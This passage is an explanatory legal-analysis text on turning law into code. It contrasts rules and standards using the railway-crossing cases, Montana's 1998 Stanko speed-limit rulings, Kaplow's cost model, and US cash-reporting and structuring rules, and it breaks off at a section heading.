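Cardozo kept some of the law in the form of a rule. He thought the result in *Goodman* was right, but for a simpler reason than the one the Court had given. On his reading of the record, Goodman had a clear space of 18 feet, about two seconds at six miles an hour, in which the train was plainly visible, and he failed to look. A driver still had to look from his seat if looking would warn him. Courts could still declare conduct negligent when it was so obviously careless that reasonable people could not disagree, but they should take their standards from how people ordinarily behave. The jury would decide everything else, and it might still find that Pokora should have used some other way to make sure the crossing was safe.

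```
if (looking from the seat would have shown the train) and not (looked):
    negligent
else:
    refer to the jury
```

This program follows the law more closely than the first but decides far fewer cases. Cardozo noted that some courts followed a simpler Pennsylvania rule, which required every driver to stop at every crossing, however clear the view, while most let the jury decide whether the driver needed to stop. The Pennsylvania rule is easier to encode than Holmes's because the program's only input is whether the vehicle stopped, but more drivers who were in no danger would be found at fault under it. Cardozo did not have to choose between the two approaches, because Pokora had stopped.

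### Montana's speed limit without a number

Montana's legislature enacted its "basic rule" on speed in 1955. From 1974 drivers also had to obey a national numerical speed limit. Congress repealed that limit in December 1995, and Montana went back to the basic rule alone for cars in daytime. At night the limits were 65 miles an hour on interstates and 55 on two-lane highways, according to the trucking news report *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*. Most accounts call the daytime rule "reasonable and prudent", but the statute's phrase for speed was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". Drivers had to take into account the traffic, their brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the grade and width of the road, its surface, and the view ahead.

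The Montana Supreme Court ended this arrangement in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). At about eight on a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Stanko's nearly new Camaro for eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour. The road was dry and almost empty, but it was narrow, with no shoulders and with hills, curves and occasional frost heaves. The officer thought 85 was unsafe there, though he never said what speed would have been safe. Two juries convicted Stanko, the second after a new trial.

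```
offence = speed > reasonable_speed(traffic, brakes, weight, grade,
                                   width, surface, view)
```

The court objected that the statute listed factors but did not show how to weigh them or which took priority. When the judges asked Montana's attorney general what speed would have been reasonable where Stanko was driving, he replied, "I cannot give you a number". They then asked about a new car on a dry interstate, on a clear day with light traffic. He said the answer would depend on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's own judgement. None of the about 190 officers on the road had guidelines giving a figure.

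A coder could have written the missing function. The court itself remarked that finding a reasonable speed on that road would require a calculation of sight distances and stopping distances. Suppose that a driver must be able to stop within the distance he can see. If *d* is that distance, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the rate of braking, the highest permitted speed *v* satisfies

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = *d*

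The officer had kept Stanko in sight from 249 to 374 feet behind, so this calculation uses 374 feet as the view ahead, although it was probably longer at some points. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, the limit is 68 miles an hour. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking half as hard, it is 46.

A program could also have used the methods of Montana's road engineers. The Montana Legislative Audit Division's *Montana Speed Limit Analysis* (1997) reports that they designed highways in rolling country for 56 or 62 miles an hour, depending on the class of road. To post a limit, they relied mainly on the 85th-percentile speed, the measured speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed. Any of these methods would have produced a working program, but a driver doing 60 would be breaking the law under one formula and obeying it under another,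 and the legislature had not chosen between them. More elaborate numerical models of a careful driver, now used for automated vehicles, require the same kind of choice.

### Void for vagueness

Stanko argued that the basic rule was void for vagueness. Under this doctrine of American constitutional law, courts refuse to enforce a criminal statute that defines its offence too loosely. The Montana court took its test from *Kolender v. Lawson*, a 1983 US Supreme Court decision. Under that test, ordinary people must be able to understand what the statute prohibits, and the statute must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court had called the second requirement more important, because a legislature that gives no guidelines leaves police, prosecutors and juries to follow their own preferences.

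The Montana Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the basic rule failed on both counts as a speed limit. A driver could not know at what speed the offence began, and each officer had to decide for himself how fast was too fast. The court struck down that part of the statute "on its face", that is, for every driver and not only Stanko.

To reach that result, the majority first had to find that the statute did not clearly forbid what Stanko had done, because someone whose conduct a law plainly covers cannot complain that it is vague. Justice Jim Regnier, dissenting, thought the statute plainly did cover driving 85 miles an hour on that road. It had steep hills and ranch access roads, and the officer testified that Stanko could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill. Regnier's view is close to Hart's argument that a word can have clear instances even when its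 boundary is doubtful. The stopping-distance formula gives Regnier some support, since both sets of assumptions put the limit well below 85, but a driver who knows that 85 is too fast still does not know whether 65 is.

Chief Justice J. A. Turnage, in his own dissent, made the weaker argument that other citizens had apparently understood the statute for forty-three years. For about half of that time, drivers had a numerical speed limit to follow because the national limit was in force.

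After the ruling, the state could still use a standard to punish dangerous driving, though not as a speed limit. The next day, in a second *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the same court upheld the same driver's convictions for reckless driving. Officers had caught him at 117 and 121 miles an hour coming over the crests of hills on a narrow road. The offence was driving "in willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property", which also contains no number, and Stanko had challenged it as vague. The court stressed that the officers had relied on the hills and the narrow road as well as his speed. Within a week, the Montana Supreme Court (1998) reversed the conviction of another driver, Leuchtman, because it rested on speed alone.

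Nobody raised the vagueness doctrine in *Goodman* or *Pokora*, although "reasonable caution" is at least as vague as "reasonable and proper". The *Kolender* test applies to penal statutes, and there are good reasons to require less precision in civil negligence law. A negligence verdict decides who bears a loss that has already happened, and somebody has to bear it however unclear the law was. The injured person starts the case, so no patrol officer chooses whom to stop. The amount at stake does not explain the difference, since an injured driver who loses a claim may be far worse off than one who pays a speeding fine.

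The Montana decision limits what a coder can do by leaving a question to a person. A program that leaves "reasonable caution" to a jury follows *Pokora*. One that left "reasonable speed" to a patrol officer would also have followed Montana's statute, but it would have kept the vagueness for which the court struck the statute down.

### The number that followed

The attorney general asked the legislature for fixed limits, and lawmakers began drafting them in January 1999, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all*. *Speed didn't kill*, by the columnist Jacoby, reports that on 28 May the highway patrol began stopping drivers who went faster than 75 miles an hour. The limits have since changed, and under the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) they are 80 on interstates outside larger urban areas, and 70 by day and 65 by night on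 most other highways. Daytime runs from half an hour before sunrise to half an hour after sunset. A driver overtaking in a passing zone on a two-lane road may exceed the limit by 10 miles an hour.

A program can apply all of this, including the exception. It would classify 85 on Stanko's road as over the limit, regardless of the weather or the state of his brakes. The legislature had to decide in advance how fast was too fast on each class of road. Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards to determine when that effort is worthwhile.

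Even below the maximum, Montana drivers must still keep to a speed that is "reasonable and prudent" for the conditions, and the Montana Legislative Audit Division notes that every state has a similar law. A program can therefore determine that a driver broke the numerical limit, but not that someone driving at 65 in thick fog obeyed the law. The standard's wording is very close to what the court struck down in 1998, so a prosecution for speed alone below the maximum might meet the same objection.

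### Deaths on Montana's roads

The best figures come from the same state auditors, who compared road deaths between 1 January and 3 September in three successive years. Montana had 151 deaths in 1995, when the national speed limit still applied. Deaths fell by 11% to 135 in 1996, the first year without a numerical daytime limit, then rose by 31% to 177 in 1997. The national trend does not explain the swing, since the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Fatalities and Travel* shows US deaths rising only from 41,817 in 1995 to 42,605 in 1997.

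Counts this small vary a lot by chance. In South Dakota, which had a speed limit of 75 mph, deaths over roughly the same months fell from 124 in 1996 to 84 in 1997. In Montana, crashes that killed more than one person accounted for about half of the rise in the first seven months of 1997.

Montana kept its numerical speed limits at night, so night-time crashes offer a rough check on whether the lack of a numerical daytime limit caused the increase in fatal crashes. On interstate, primary and secondary highways, the auditors' counts for January to July add up to 42 fatal crashes by day in 1996 and 47 in 1997. At night they rose from 32 to 38. If the lack of a daytime limit had caused the increase, daytime crashes should have risen more sharply than night-time ones, and they did not. The check is weak because neither year had a numerical daytime limit. The auditors had no comparable detail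 for 1995, and their database did not record drivers' speeds.

Average speeds on rural interstates rose from 64.5 miles an hour in the last year of the national limit to about 67 in 1997. Most drivers evidently settled on a moderate speed, even though nobody could have computed it from the statute. Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* quotes the writer Walter Kirn, who recalled that the vague rule made him drive more consciously and that he later treated the 75 limit as a minimum.

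Studies of other states give firmer evidence that higher limits increase deaths. IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers, cites early evaluations that found deaths rose 9 to 17% after the national limit ended. Those states mostly raised their numerical limits, so the studies cannot show what happens when a state replaces a number with a standard.

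## Kaplow's hazardous waste example: when a rule costs less than a standard

When Montana's lawmakers set numerical speed limits, they decided in advance how fast people could drive, which drivers, patrol officers and courts had been working out for each journey. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses when it costs less to decide what a law requires at the start than case by case. One of its examples is a law on the disposal of hazardous waste.

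Suppose a legislature wants people to be careful with chemicals that can poison soil or water. A standard would tell them to dispose of waste with care appropriate to its dangers. A rule would list the dangerous chemicals and prescribe what to do with each. Either way, somebody has to find out how dangerous a chemical is. Under the rule, an agency does this before anyone throws the chemical away. Under the standard, the owner of the waste has to guess what a court would think, and if a dispute follows, the court has to investigate the chemical.

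### The cost inequality

A rule usually costs more to make than a standard, because the agency has to study each chemical and decide how people should treat it. A rule usually costs less to learn, because looking up a chemical in a list is easier than predicting a court's judgment. Everyone who has waste and wants to obey the law bears this cost. A rule is also usually cheaper to apply, because the court only has to find out what the chemical was and what the owner did with it, but this cost arises only when there is a dispute.

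Let *M* be the extra cost of making the rule, *L* the amount it saves each person in learning the law, and *A* the amount it saves in each dispute. If people dispose of the chemical *n* times while the law lasts, and a share *q* of those disposals leads to a dispute, the rule is cheaper when

*M* < *n*(*L* + *qA*)

The result depends heavily on *n*, the number of disposals. Thousands of garages throw away used motor oil, but only a few laboratories may need to throw away a particular research chemical. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule for either substance costs $210,000 to make and a standard costs $10,000. Learning the law costs $10 per disposal under the rule and $60 under the standard. One disposal in a hundred leads to a dispute, which costs $500 to resolve under the rule and $5,500 under the standard.

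| Cost | Motor oil, rule | Motor oil, standard | Research chemical, rule | Research chemical, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposals | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Making the law | $210,000 | $10,000 | $210,000 | $10,000 |
| Learning it | $500,000 | $3,000,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Applying it | $250,000 | $2,750,000 | $500 | $5,500 |
| Total | $960,000 | $5,760,000 | $211,500 | $21,500 |

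The rule costs $200,000 more to make than the standard but saves $100 per disposal, so it becomes cheaper after 2,000 disposals. A legislature can use both in one statute, with a rule that lists motor oil and a general duty of care that covers rare chemicals.

Precedent narrows the gap between rules and standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) gives the example of a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats. If one court holds that a flat without heating is uninhabitable, and later courts treat that decision as binding, landlords have a rule about heating even though the statute has not changed. In the same way, the second laboratory to throw away a chemical could look up what a court decided about the first. It would no longer need to pay for a prediction of how a court would rule, but it would have to wait until a court had decided a dispute.

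### When people guess wrong and when rules fit badly

The comparison so far assumes that people behave the same way under either law. Kaplow points out that they are more likely to follow a law whose requirements they can learn cheaply. A householder with one can of solvent will probably not pay $60 to find out how a court would decide. Some householders will pour the solvent down the drain, and others will pay for treatment that it doesn't need. A rule reduces both kinds of mistake.

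On the other hand, a list can put a chemical in the wrong category, or treat a spoonful like a tankful. Let *F* be the average cost per disposal of the rule's bad fit, less the cost of the mistakes that people make under the standard. The condition becomes

*M* < *n*(*L* + *qA* − *F*)

If *F* is $50, the rule pays for itself after 4,000 disposals. If *F* is $100 or more, it never does, however often people throw the chemical away. This helps to explain *Pokora*. Drivers cross railway tracks constantly, and Holmes's requirement to get out and look was easy to learn and apply. Frequency alone would have favored the rule, but it made some drivers do something useless or dangerous.

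Frequency is therefore a reason to use a rule only when the acts are alike in the ways that matter. Korobkin adds that they must stay alike over time. A safety device may be too expensive to justify one year and cheap enough the next, so a rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting it would then need rewriting. A standard that requires every precaution worth its cost can stay as it is, but manufacturers have to keep working out which precautions it covers.

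### Early or late, simple or complex

Kaplow's distinction between when a law's content is decided and how complex it is matters more to a coder than the inequality does, because the content must exist before anyone can program it but doesn't have to be short.

| Law on waste | When someone settles its content | Detail | Can a program apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mercury in the landfill | Before people act | Simple | Yes |
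| A limit in grams for each of 3,000 chemicals, varying with container and soil | Before people act | Complex | Yes |
| "Reasonable care", where courts consider only how toxic the waste was | After people act | Simple | No, because nobody has fixed how toxic is too toxic |
| "Reasonable care", where courts weigh toxicity, quantity, groundwater and the cost of alternatives | After people act | Complex | No |

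The administrative lawyer Colin Diver separated some of these qualities in 1983, in an article on how precise agencies' rules should be. He wanted a rule's words to be transparent (people understand them in the same way), accessible (people can apply them without too much effort) and congruent (applying them produces the result the policy calls for). His example was a law to keep unfit pilots from flying commercial aircraft. A ban on flying after age 60 is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets sick ones of 59 fly. A ban on any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk follows the policy more closely, but people will disagree about whom it covers. A third version used long tables that combined age, experience, blood pressure and many other measurements. It could be transparent and fit the policy well, but few people could work out how to use the tables.

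A computer makes the long tables much more practical because it can search 3,000 chemicals about as easily as a person checks one. Detail that once made a law too expensive to learn may now cost its users almost nothing. Somebody still has to measure a pilot's blood pressure or the waste in a drum. An agency also has to decide what belongs in each row of the table, and software does not make that decision less expensive.

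Kaplow argues that people who complain that rules are over-inclusive and under-inclusive are often comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. If a court would always weigh toxicity, quantity and distance from groundwater in the same way, lawmakers could put that weighting into a formula and get the same results. A standard under which judges looked only at toxicity would be as crude as a short list. Much of the bad fit that people blame on rules therefore comes from leaving out detail. Fuller's ban on sleeping in the station, for example, would not have covered his passenger if it had applied only to people who lie down or bring bedding.

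However, it is often sensible for lawmakers to stop adding detail early, because they have to provide for combinations of facts that may never occur, while a court investigates only the combination in front of it. They also cannot provide for something they have not thought of, like the electric scooter in the park. A coder whose program gives crude results should first ask whether the responsible authority could supply more detail. Only the cases that remain unresolved need to go to an official.

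### Precision, and what lawmakers use it for

In a 1974 economic analysis, the economist Isaac Ehrlich and the lawyer Richard Posner reasoned that precise laws discourage unwanted conduct more effectively and leave less to argue about in court, but cost more to negotiate in a legislature and go out of date sooner. They argued that lawmakers should add precision until a little more would cost as much as it saved. Kaplow noticed that "precision" mixes detail with timing, which have different costs.

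According to Johnston's *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* (1991), Posner expected law to become more precise as society and technology grew more complex. Holmes similarly thought that judges would first leave a type of accident to juries, learn from their verdicts, and then turn what they learned into rules. He tried to do roughly this for railway crossings in *Goodman*. The legal realist Karl Llewellyn predicted instead that judges would openly weigh the considerations on each side and that this would make their decisions easier to predict.

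Johnston found that neither prediction had been very accurate. Judges had replaced rules with balancing in many areas, but decisions had not become predictable. In his economic model, law swings between rules and balancing without settling on either. The crossing cases and Montana's speed limits both seem to follow this pattern, but they only weakly support the model. Johnston was modelling how litigation changes judge-made law, whereas Congress and a constitutional ruling moved Montana's law back and forth.

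Duncan Kennedy, of the critical legal studies movement, argued in 1976 that the choice between rules and standards also expresses a view about how people should treat one another. Rules suit individualism because they let people pursue their own interests within set limits without considering anyone else, while standards suit altruism because they require people to consider others' needs. On this view, a cost comparison leaves out this moral choice. If a factory dumps exactly the permitted amount of waste next to a playground, it has obeyed the rule, but Kennedy would object to the permission as well as to any damage.

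The connection between form and values is looser than this suggests. Ireland's means-tested pension uses exact savings bands to redistribute money to people who need it, while a court can use "reasonableness" to protect a business from its customers. Johnston reports that other scholars attacked Kennedy's scheme forcefully and that Kennedy apparently gave up the idea of a strong link. Values still affect the comparison, because someone has to choose which costs to count, and a person who cares about neighbourliness will put a higher figure on *F*.

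### People who misjudge the law

Kaplow's framework treats people as fairly good at weighing costs and risks, and Korobkin asks what changes when they are not. Psychologists have found that people read ambiguous information in their own favour. In one set of experiments, participants given the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they were playing.

This self-serving bias makes standards more expensive. A biased factory owner will tend to think that the factory's methods are reasonable, whereas economists had expected cautious people to keep well within an uncertain law. If a leak leads to a dispute, both sides will expect to win and will be slower to settle than under a rule, which leaves them less to disagree about.

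Courts are also prone to hindsight bias, in which people who know that something happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. A judge who has seen the poisoned well may therefore find a laboratory careless for taking a risk that was reasonable at the time. Korobkin infers that standards may be over-inclusive in practice, even though in theory they can fit every case. Psychologists have found the bias hard to remove by training or experience, so he suggests that it may sometimes be possible to keep the outcome from jurors until they have decided what was reasonable. A coder whose program leaves "reasonable care" to an official could take the same precaution by showing the official only what the laboratory knew when it acted.

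Some of Korobkin's points favour standards. A law can define reasonable disposal as whatever other firms in the industry do, and a manufacturer may find that easier to learn than a complicated rule. In the inequality, *L* would then be negative. Rules can also make bargains harder to reach. If a law forbids noise above 100 decibels, a sleeper with a noisy neighbour clearly owns the right to quiet. People tend to demand more for something they own than they would pay for it, so the sleeper may refuse an offer that would have left both neighbours better off. Under a ban on "unreasonable" noise, neither neighbour is sure who owns the right, so they may find it easier to agree.

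A clear numerical limit can also change what people consider polite. If the limit is 100 decibels, some neighbours will turn their music down to that level because they have learned from the law what the community expects. Others who would have been quieter may decide that 99 decibels is polite enough.

Because some of these effects favor rules and others favor standards, Korobkin concludes that lawmakers can list the factors for choosing between the two but can't give them fixed weights. That choice is therefore itself governed by a standard. A computer could solve the inequality once somebody had estimated *L* and *F*, but most of the disagreement is about those estimates.

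### Costs that only the regulated know

Kaplow's lawmakers can discover the right level of care if they pay for the research. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator that cannot, because only the firms know what it would cost them to comply. In their example, the regulator wants banks to hold more capital as a cushion against losses. In their illustration, the extra capital is worth 0.75 to the public and costs a bank either 0.1 or 1. The regulator would like the low-cost bank to hold it and the high-cost bank not to, but cannot tell them apart.

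Suppose there is only one bank and the odds are even. A rule that requires the extra capital is equally likely to produce a gain of 0.65 or a loss of 0.25, for an average gain of 0.20. A rule that doesn't require it produces neither, so the regulator would choose the first rule.

Under a standard, the regulator tells the bank to take due care, watches what it does, and then sets the capital requirement. A bank that changes its capital afterwards pays an adjustment cost, say 0.15. The bank raises its capital at the outset because it expects that the regulator would otherwise force it to do so later. The regulator then sets a low requirement. A high-cost bank pays 0.15 to bring its capital back down, but a low-cost bank keeps the extra capital, which costs it only 0.1. The average gain is 0.25, so the standard does better than the rule.

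The result changes if adjustment costs 0.7. Forcing even a low-cost bank to raise its capital would now cost 0.8 in total, more than the public would gain. The bank knows this, so it starts with low capital, and the regulator has no good reason to object. The standard therefore achieves nothing, and the strict rule is better. A single large firm can influence a standard this way, but no firm can do so alone when there are many small ones, and the regulator can often learn from what they do as a group.

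Kotowski and colleagues deliberately keep their model simple and leave out Kaplow's research costs, but it still shows a disadvantage of writing a law as code. A coder who writes a threshold into a program can use only what people know at the time. A regulator with a standard can wait to see which chemical companies switch to a cleaner process before deciding what to require of the others.

### An instruction for every situation

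These trade-offs exist partly because working out in advance what the law should require in every situation is expensive. Casey and Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that big data and AI would remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands, which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives. Each person would receive the command for their situation when they needed it.

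A laboratory worker might scan the label on a drum and see which container to use, based on the chemical, the quantity, the weather and the load on the local treatment plant. The legislature would have written something that looks like a standard, but the worker would have less to learn than under a rule. Traffic signals that respond to sensors already work a little like this. A "give way" sign leaves the decision to the driver, a stop sign makes everyone stop even when the road is empty, and a responsive signal gives an instruction suited to the traffic.

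In the inequality, *M* would fall because the machine would supply the detail, the rule's bad fit would shrink, and people would spend hardly anything on learning the law. But the machine needs a goal precise enough to calculate with. It would set every speed limit at zero if its only goal were to minimise road deaths, and forbid laboratories to produce waste if its only goal were to prevent poisoning. Lawmakers would have to specify how much research, money or convenience they would give up for a given reduction in risk.

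Legislators can pass an ordinary law without agreeing on its goal. They can vote for a speed limit of 80 miles an hour although some want to save fuel, some want to prevent crashes, and some want to shorten journeys. Hart thought that legislators often have no settled aim for cases they have not considered, and a micro-directive would need one for every case. Casey and Niblett have since accepted that lawmakers must choose a goal first, and that conventional law may last wherever they cannot agree on one. Criminal sentencing is a likely example, because a judge who wants to deter crime will consider different facts from one who wants to punish offenders as they deserve.

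Lawmakers could avoid stating a goal by having the machine predict what judges would decide. This might suit a question such as whether a worker is an employee or a contractor, where there are many decisions but little agreement about the purpose of the distinction. But even a machine that predicted judgements of reasonableness very well would make the preferences of past judges the goal, including any bias that most of them shared. If people followed its predictions and stopped going to court, judges would stop producing new decisions, and the law would stay as it was when the machine learned it.

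Prediction is also weakest where Kaplow's analysis most favours standards. A model could learn from thousands of disputes about motor oil, but motor oil is common enough to justify an ordinary rule anyway. A research chemical that only a few laboratories throw away has little or no case law. A model could extrapolate from similar chemicals, as a judge might, but somebody has to decide which similarities matter.

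### Reasons, and laws that people share

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale has a different objection to replacing legal judgement with computation. He accepts that software is useful where both the law and the facts are clear, and he wants it to assist lawyers and officials more widely. But he argues that people are entitled to reasons, expressed in language by a person responsible for the decision, and to a chance to appeal. A prediction that a court would probably have ruled against someone does not give them a reason they can dispute.

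This objection is stronger against micro-directives than against encoded rules. Few people think Montana's speed limit is illegitimate because nobody at the roadside explains why it is 80 and not 75. Legislators debated the number and published it, and any driver can check whether an officer applied it correctly. A program that encodes the limit can show which condition a driver failed. A worker whose screen gives a different instruction each hour has nothing comparable to check, unless the system also produces an accurate explanation of how it reached each instruction.

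In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) examine the case for replacing general rules with norms tailored to individuals, and what this would mean for the rule of law. One difficulty is that without general laws, people would find it harder to check on their government. Two neighbours with identical drums of solvent can compare how an inspector treated them, because the same law covers both. If each had a personal instruction based on data about them, a difference in treatment might be good tailoring, a mistake or favouritism, and they could not easily tell which.

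### How AI changes each cost

Cheaper computation can favour either rules or standards, depending on which cost it reduces. In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, John McGinnis reaches the opposite conclusion to Casey and Niblett. He argues that better legal search and prediction will make standards more attractive by reducing their main disadvantage, which is that people find it hard to know how courts will apply them. Both arguments rely on machines that can predict legal outcomes, but Casey and Niblett expect lawmakers to use the predictions to write commands, while McGinnis expects people to use them to understand standards that remain open-ended.

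In the invented waste example, the two effects partly or fully offset each other, depending on their size. If an AI adviser cuts the cost of understanding the standard from $60 to $15, the rule saves only $55 per disposal and needs about 3,600 disposals to pay for itself, up from 2,000. If AI also halves the extra cost of making the rule, the number falls to about 1,800, close to the original figure. The general claim that AI makes law cheaper is therefore not enough to determine whether legislatures should write more rules.

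AI-drafted models of legislation, like those of the Dutch planning act, could greatly reduce the cost of programming a law once its content has been decided. But much of the expense of a new rule comes from studying the chemicals and getting people to agree on a limit. AI may speed up the studies, but drafting a rule faster will not settle a disagreement between a chemical company and the people who live next to it. Agencies and firms may also prefer whichever reading of a standard is easiest to program, and so turn the standard into a rule that no legislature considered.

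In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) warns against writing special laws for each new technology, including generative AI. He sees a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which an invention causes wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues that these laws protect established companies, discourage experiments, and replace old legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules".

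Part of this argument fits the inequality. A rule about a fast-changing technology has a short life, so it governs fewer acts before lawmakers have to pay for another. In the waste example, an act that people perform 1,000 times a year justifies a rule that lasts ten years, because 10,000 is well above 2,000. If the rule goes out of date every year, it covers only 1,000 acts and costs more than it saves. But relying on old principles can also protect established firms, because a small company may be less able than a large one to pay for advice on what "reasonable care" means for a product that no court has considered.

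More radically, code could directly control what people do. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (2025), by Zodi and Bodig, discusses some scholars' belief that computer algorithms will soon become the most important means of controlling behaviour and may even replace law as we know it. Applied to waste, this could mean a sensor in a laboratory drain that closes the valve when it detects solvent. Nobody would need to learn a rule about solvent, and courts would have few violations to judge.

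Such a valve would remove most of the costs of learning and applying the law, but it would do more harm when the rule fits a case badly. If a worker breaks a written rule by pouring solvent down an ordinary drain to stop a fire from spreading, she can explain afterwards why it was the right thing to do. A closed valve would prevent her from pouring it away at all. Similarly, an ambulance driver can ignore a sign that bans vehicles from the park, but not a locked gate.

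## Two bright lines in operation: cash reports and AI training compute

A program only has to compare two numbers to apply a bright-line threshold, but lawmakers surround thresholds with other law that is much harder to encode. One such threshold requires American banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under another, the European Union presumes that an AI model has especially powerful capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

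### The $10,000 test

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the US Treasury require reports that help investigators follow money, and the Treasury chose the $10,000 threshold in 1972. The federal regulation *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* requires a bank to report each deposit, withdrawal or other payment that involves "a transaction in currency of more than $10,000". Exactly $10,000 needs no report. Wolters Kluwer's compliance guide *General rule and definitions* explains that "transaction in currency" means physically handing over cash, so cheques and electronic transfers do not count.

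If this test applied to each transaction separately, a customer could avoid it by taking $9,000 to each of three branches. The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* therefore requires the bank to treat several transactions as one if the bank "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they bring in more than $10,000, or take out more than that, during one business day. The bank's domestic branches all count together. Cash deposited at night, at a weekend or on a holiday counts as received on the next business day.

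For deposits, a program could keep a running total for each person and each day:

```
for each deposit:
    day = business_day(deposit)
    for each person in {who brought the cash, whose account it is}:
        total[person, day] += amount

for each person and day:
    if total[person, day] > 10000: report
```

Suppose that Ben and Carla both work for a café, and that Ben sometimes does an errand for the florist next door.

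| Deposit | Brought by | Account | Amount | Business day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday morning | Carla | Café | $6,000 | Friday |
| Friday afternoon, another branch | Ben | Café | $4,000 | Friday |
| Saturday | Carla | Café | $5,500 | Monday |
| Monday | Ben | Café | $4,800 | Monday |
| Tuesday | Ben | Café | $7,000 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Ben | Florist | $3,500 | Tuesday |

The café's total for Friday is exactly $10,000, so the bank does not report it. Saturday's cash counts toward Monday's total, bringing it to $10,300, which the bank must report. On Tuesday neither business reaches the threshold, but Ben has brought in $10,500 altogether, so the bank must file a report.

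### What the bank knows and what it can measure

Tuesday's report depends on the bank knowing that Ben made both deposits, but a teller who takes $3,500 for a florist might not ask his name. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, interviewed 13 banks and credit unions for *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Some recorded who brought the cash for every transaction, and others did so only from a low amount, such as $500. Three large banks did not record this for transactions below $10,000. Two banks could therefore run the same program on Ben's deposits and only one would report him.

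The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, lets a bank tick a box marked "aggregate transactions" if it identified none of the people who brought the cash, every transaction was below the threshold, and at least one took place at a teller's window. These instructions don't specify how hard the bank should have tried to find out who Ben was. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the rules on adding up transactions, and FinCEN agreed.

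Even "who brought the cash" needs interpretation. According to FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses* (2012), if a guard collects the café's takings as the bank's agent, the person making the transaction is the employee who hands over the cash, not the guard. A coder therefore has to know about the contract between the bank and the security company before deciding whose total the cash counts toward.

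Other thresholds in the scheme are precise but hard to check. Banks may exempt some regular business customers from the reports, but an unlisted company cannot qualify if more than 50% of its gross revenue comes from certain activities, such as gaming, selling cars or transmitting money. This test could be written in one line of code, but the revenue figure it requires can be hard to find. A bank can count the cash a petrol station deposits, but it cannot easily see how much of the station's revenue comes from sending customers' money abroad. Some banks told GAO that they were reluctant to exempt such businesses for this reason. Large and regional banks generally said that using exemptions took more time and carried more risk than filing the reports, so many would rather file reports the government may not need.

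### Deposits split on purpose

Adding up a day's transactions does not stop a customer from depositing $9,000 on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday. Like Fuller's man with the blanket, the customer defeats the rule's purpose without violating its wording. A longer period would catch these two deposits, but customers could then space their deposits further apart.

Congress instead made the evasion a crime in 1986. *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year. The offence does not depend on where the money came from, so a shopkeeper who splits up honest takings to avoid the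 form also commits it.

The definition of structuring covers cash "in any amount", at one or more banks, on one or more days, so nobody can avoid it by staying below a set amount. This solves the problem of evasion, but the definition lacks the fixed threshold that made the original rule easy to program.

*Appendix G*, from the FFIEC, the council of US federal bank regulators, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. Bank staff should not assume that this is structuring, and may need to check the customer's account history and find out more about the deposits. A market trader might have had two similar days, while another customer with identical deposits might have split $19,800 to avoid the report. A program given only the dates and amounts cannot distinguish the two customers, although only the second has committed a crime.

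A program can still list people worth looking at, such as everyone who made two deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 in a week. More data would improve the list. If the trader's deposits match the stall's card sales, they are probably takings, and if another customer asked a teller how to avoid the form, the purpose is fairly clear. But somebody still has to infer the purpose from this evidence. A coder who defined structuring as "two deposits above $9,000 in a week" would replace the offence with a different one, and customers would soon learn to avoid it by depositing $8,900.

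### The duty to report suspicion

Banks must file suspicious activity reports, which Congress authorised the Treasury to require in 1992. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which FinCEN issued with four other regulators, sets out when a bank must report possible structuring. The transactions must total at least $5,000, and the bank must know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that someone designed them to evade the reporting requirements. The bank does not have to prove what the customer intended. It generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

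The $5,000 floor and the deadlines are bright lines, but "reason to suspect" is a standard. Under the same guidance, transactions at or near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a suspicious activity report. There must also be some information that the customer is trying to avoid a cash report. A program that filed a suspicious activity report whenever a deposit fell just short of $10,000 would apply a rule that the regulators have expressly rejected.

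Banks may use automated monitoring, and the guidance expects them to adjust it to the risk posed by their products, locations and customers. The software flags transactions, and a person decides whether they are suspicious. But nobody has to record a decision not to report. A developer who wanted to train or test a program on these decisions would have millions of examples of transactions judged suspicious, but no reliable record of the cases in which bank staff looked at odd deposits and found an innocent explanation.

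### How investigators use the two reports

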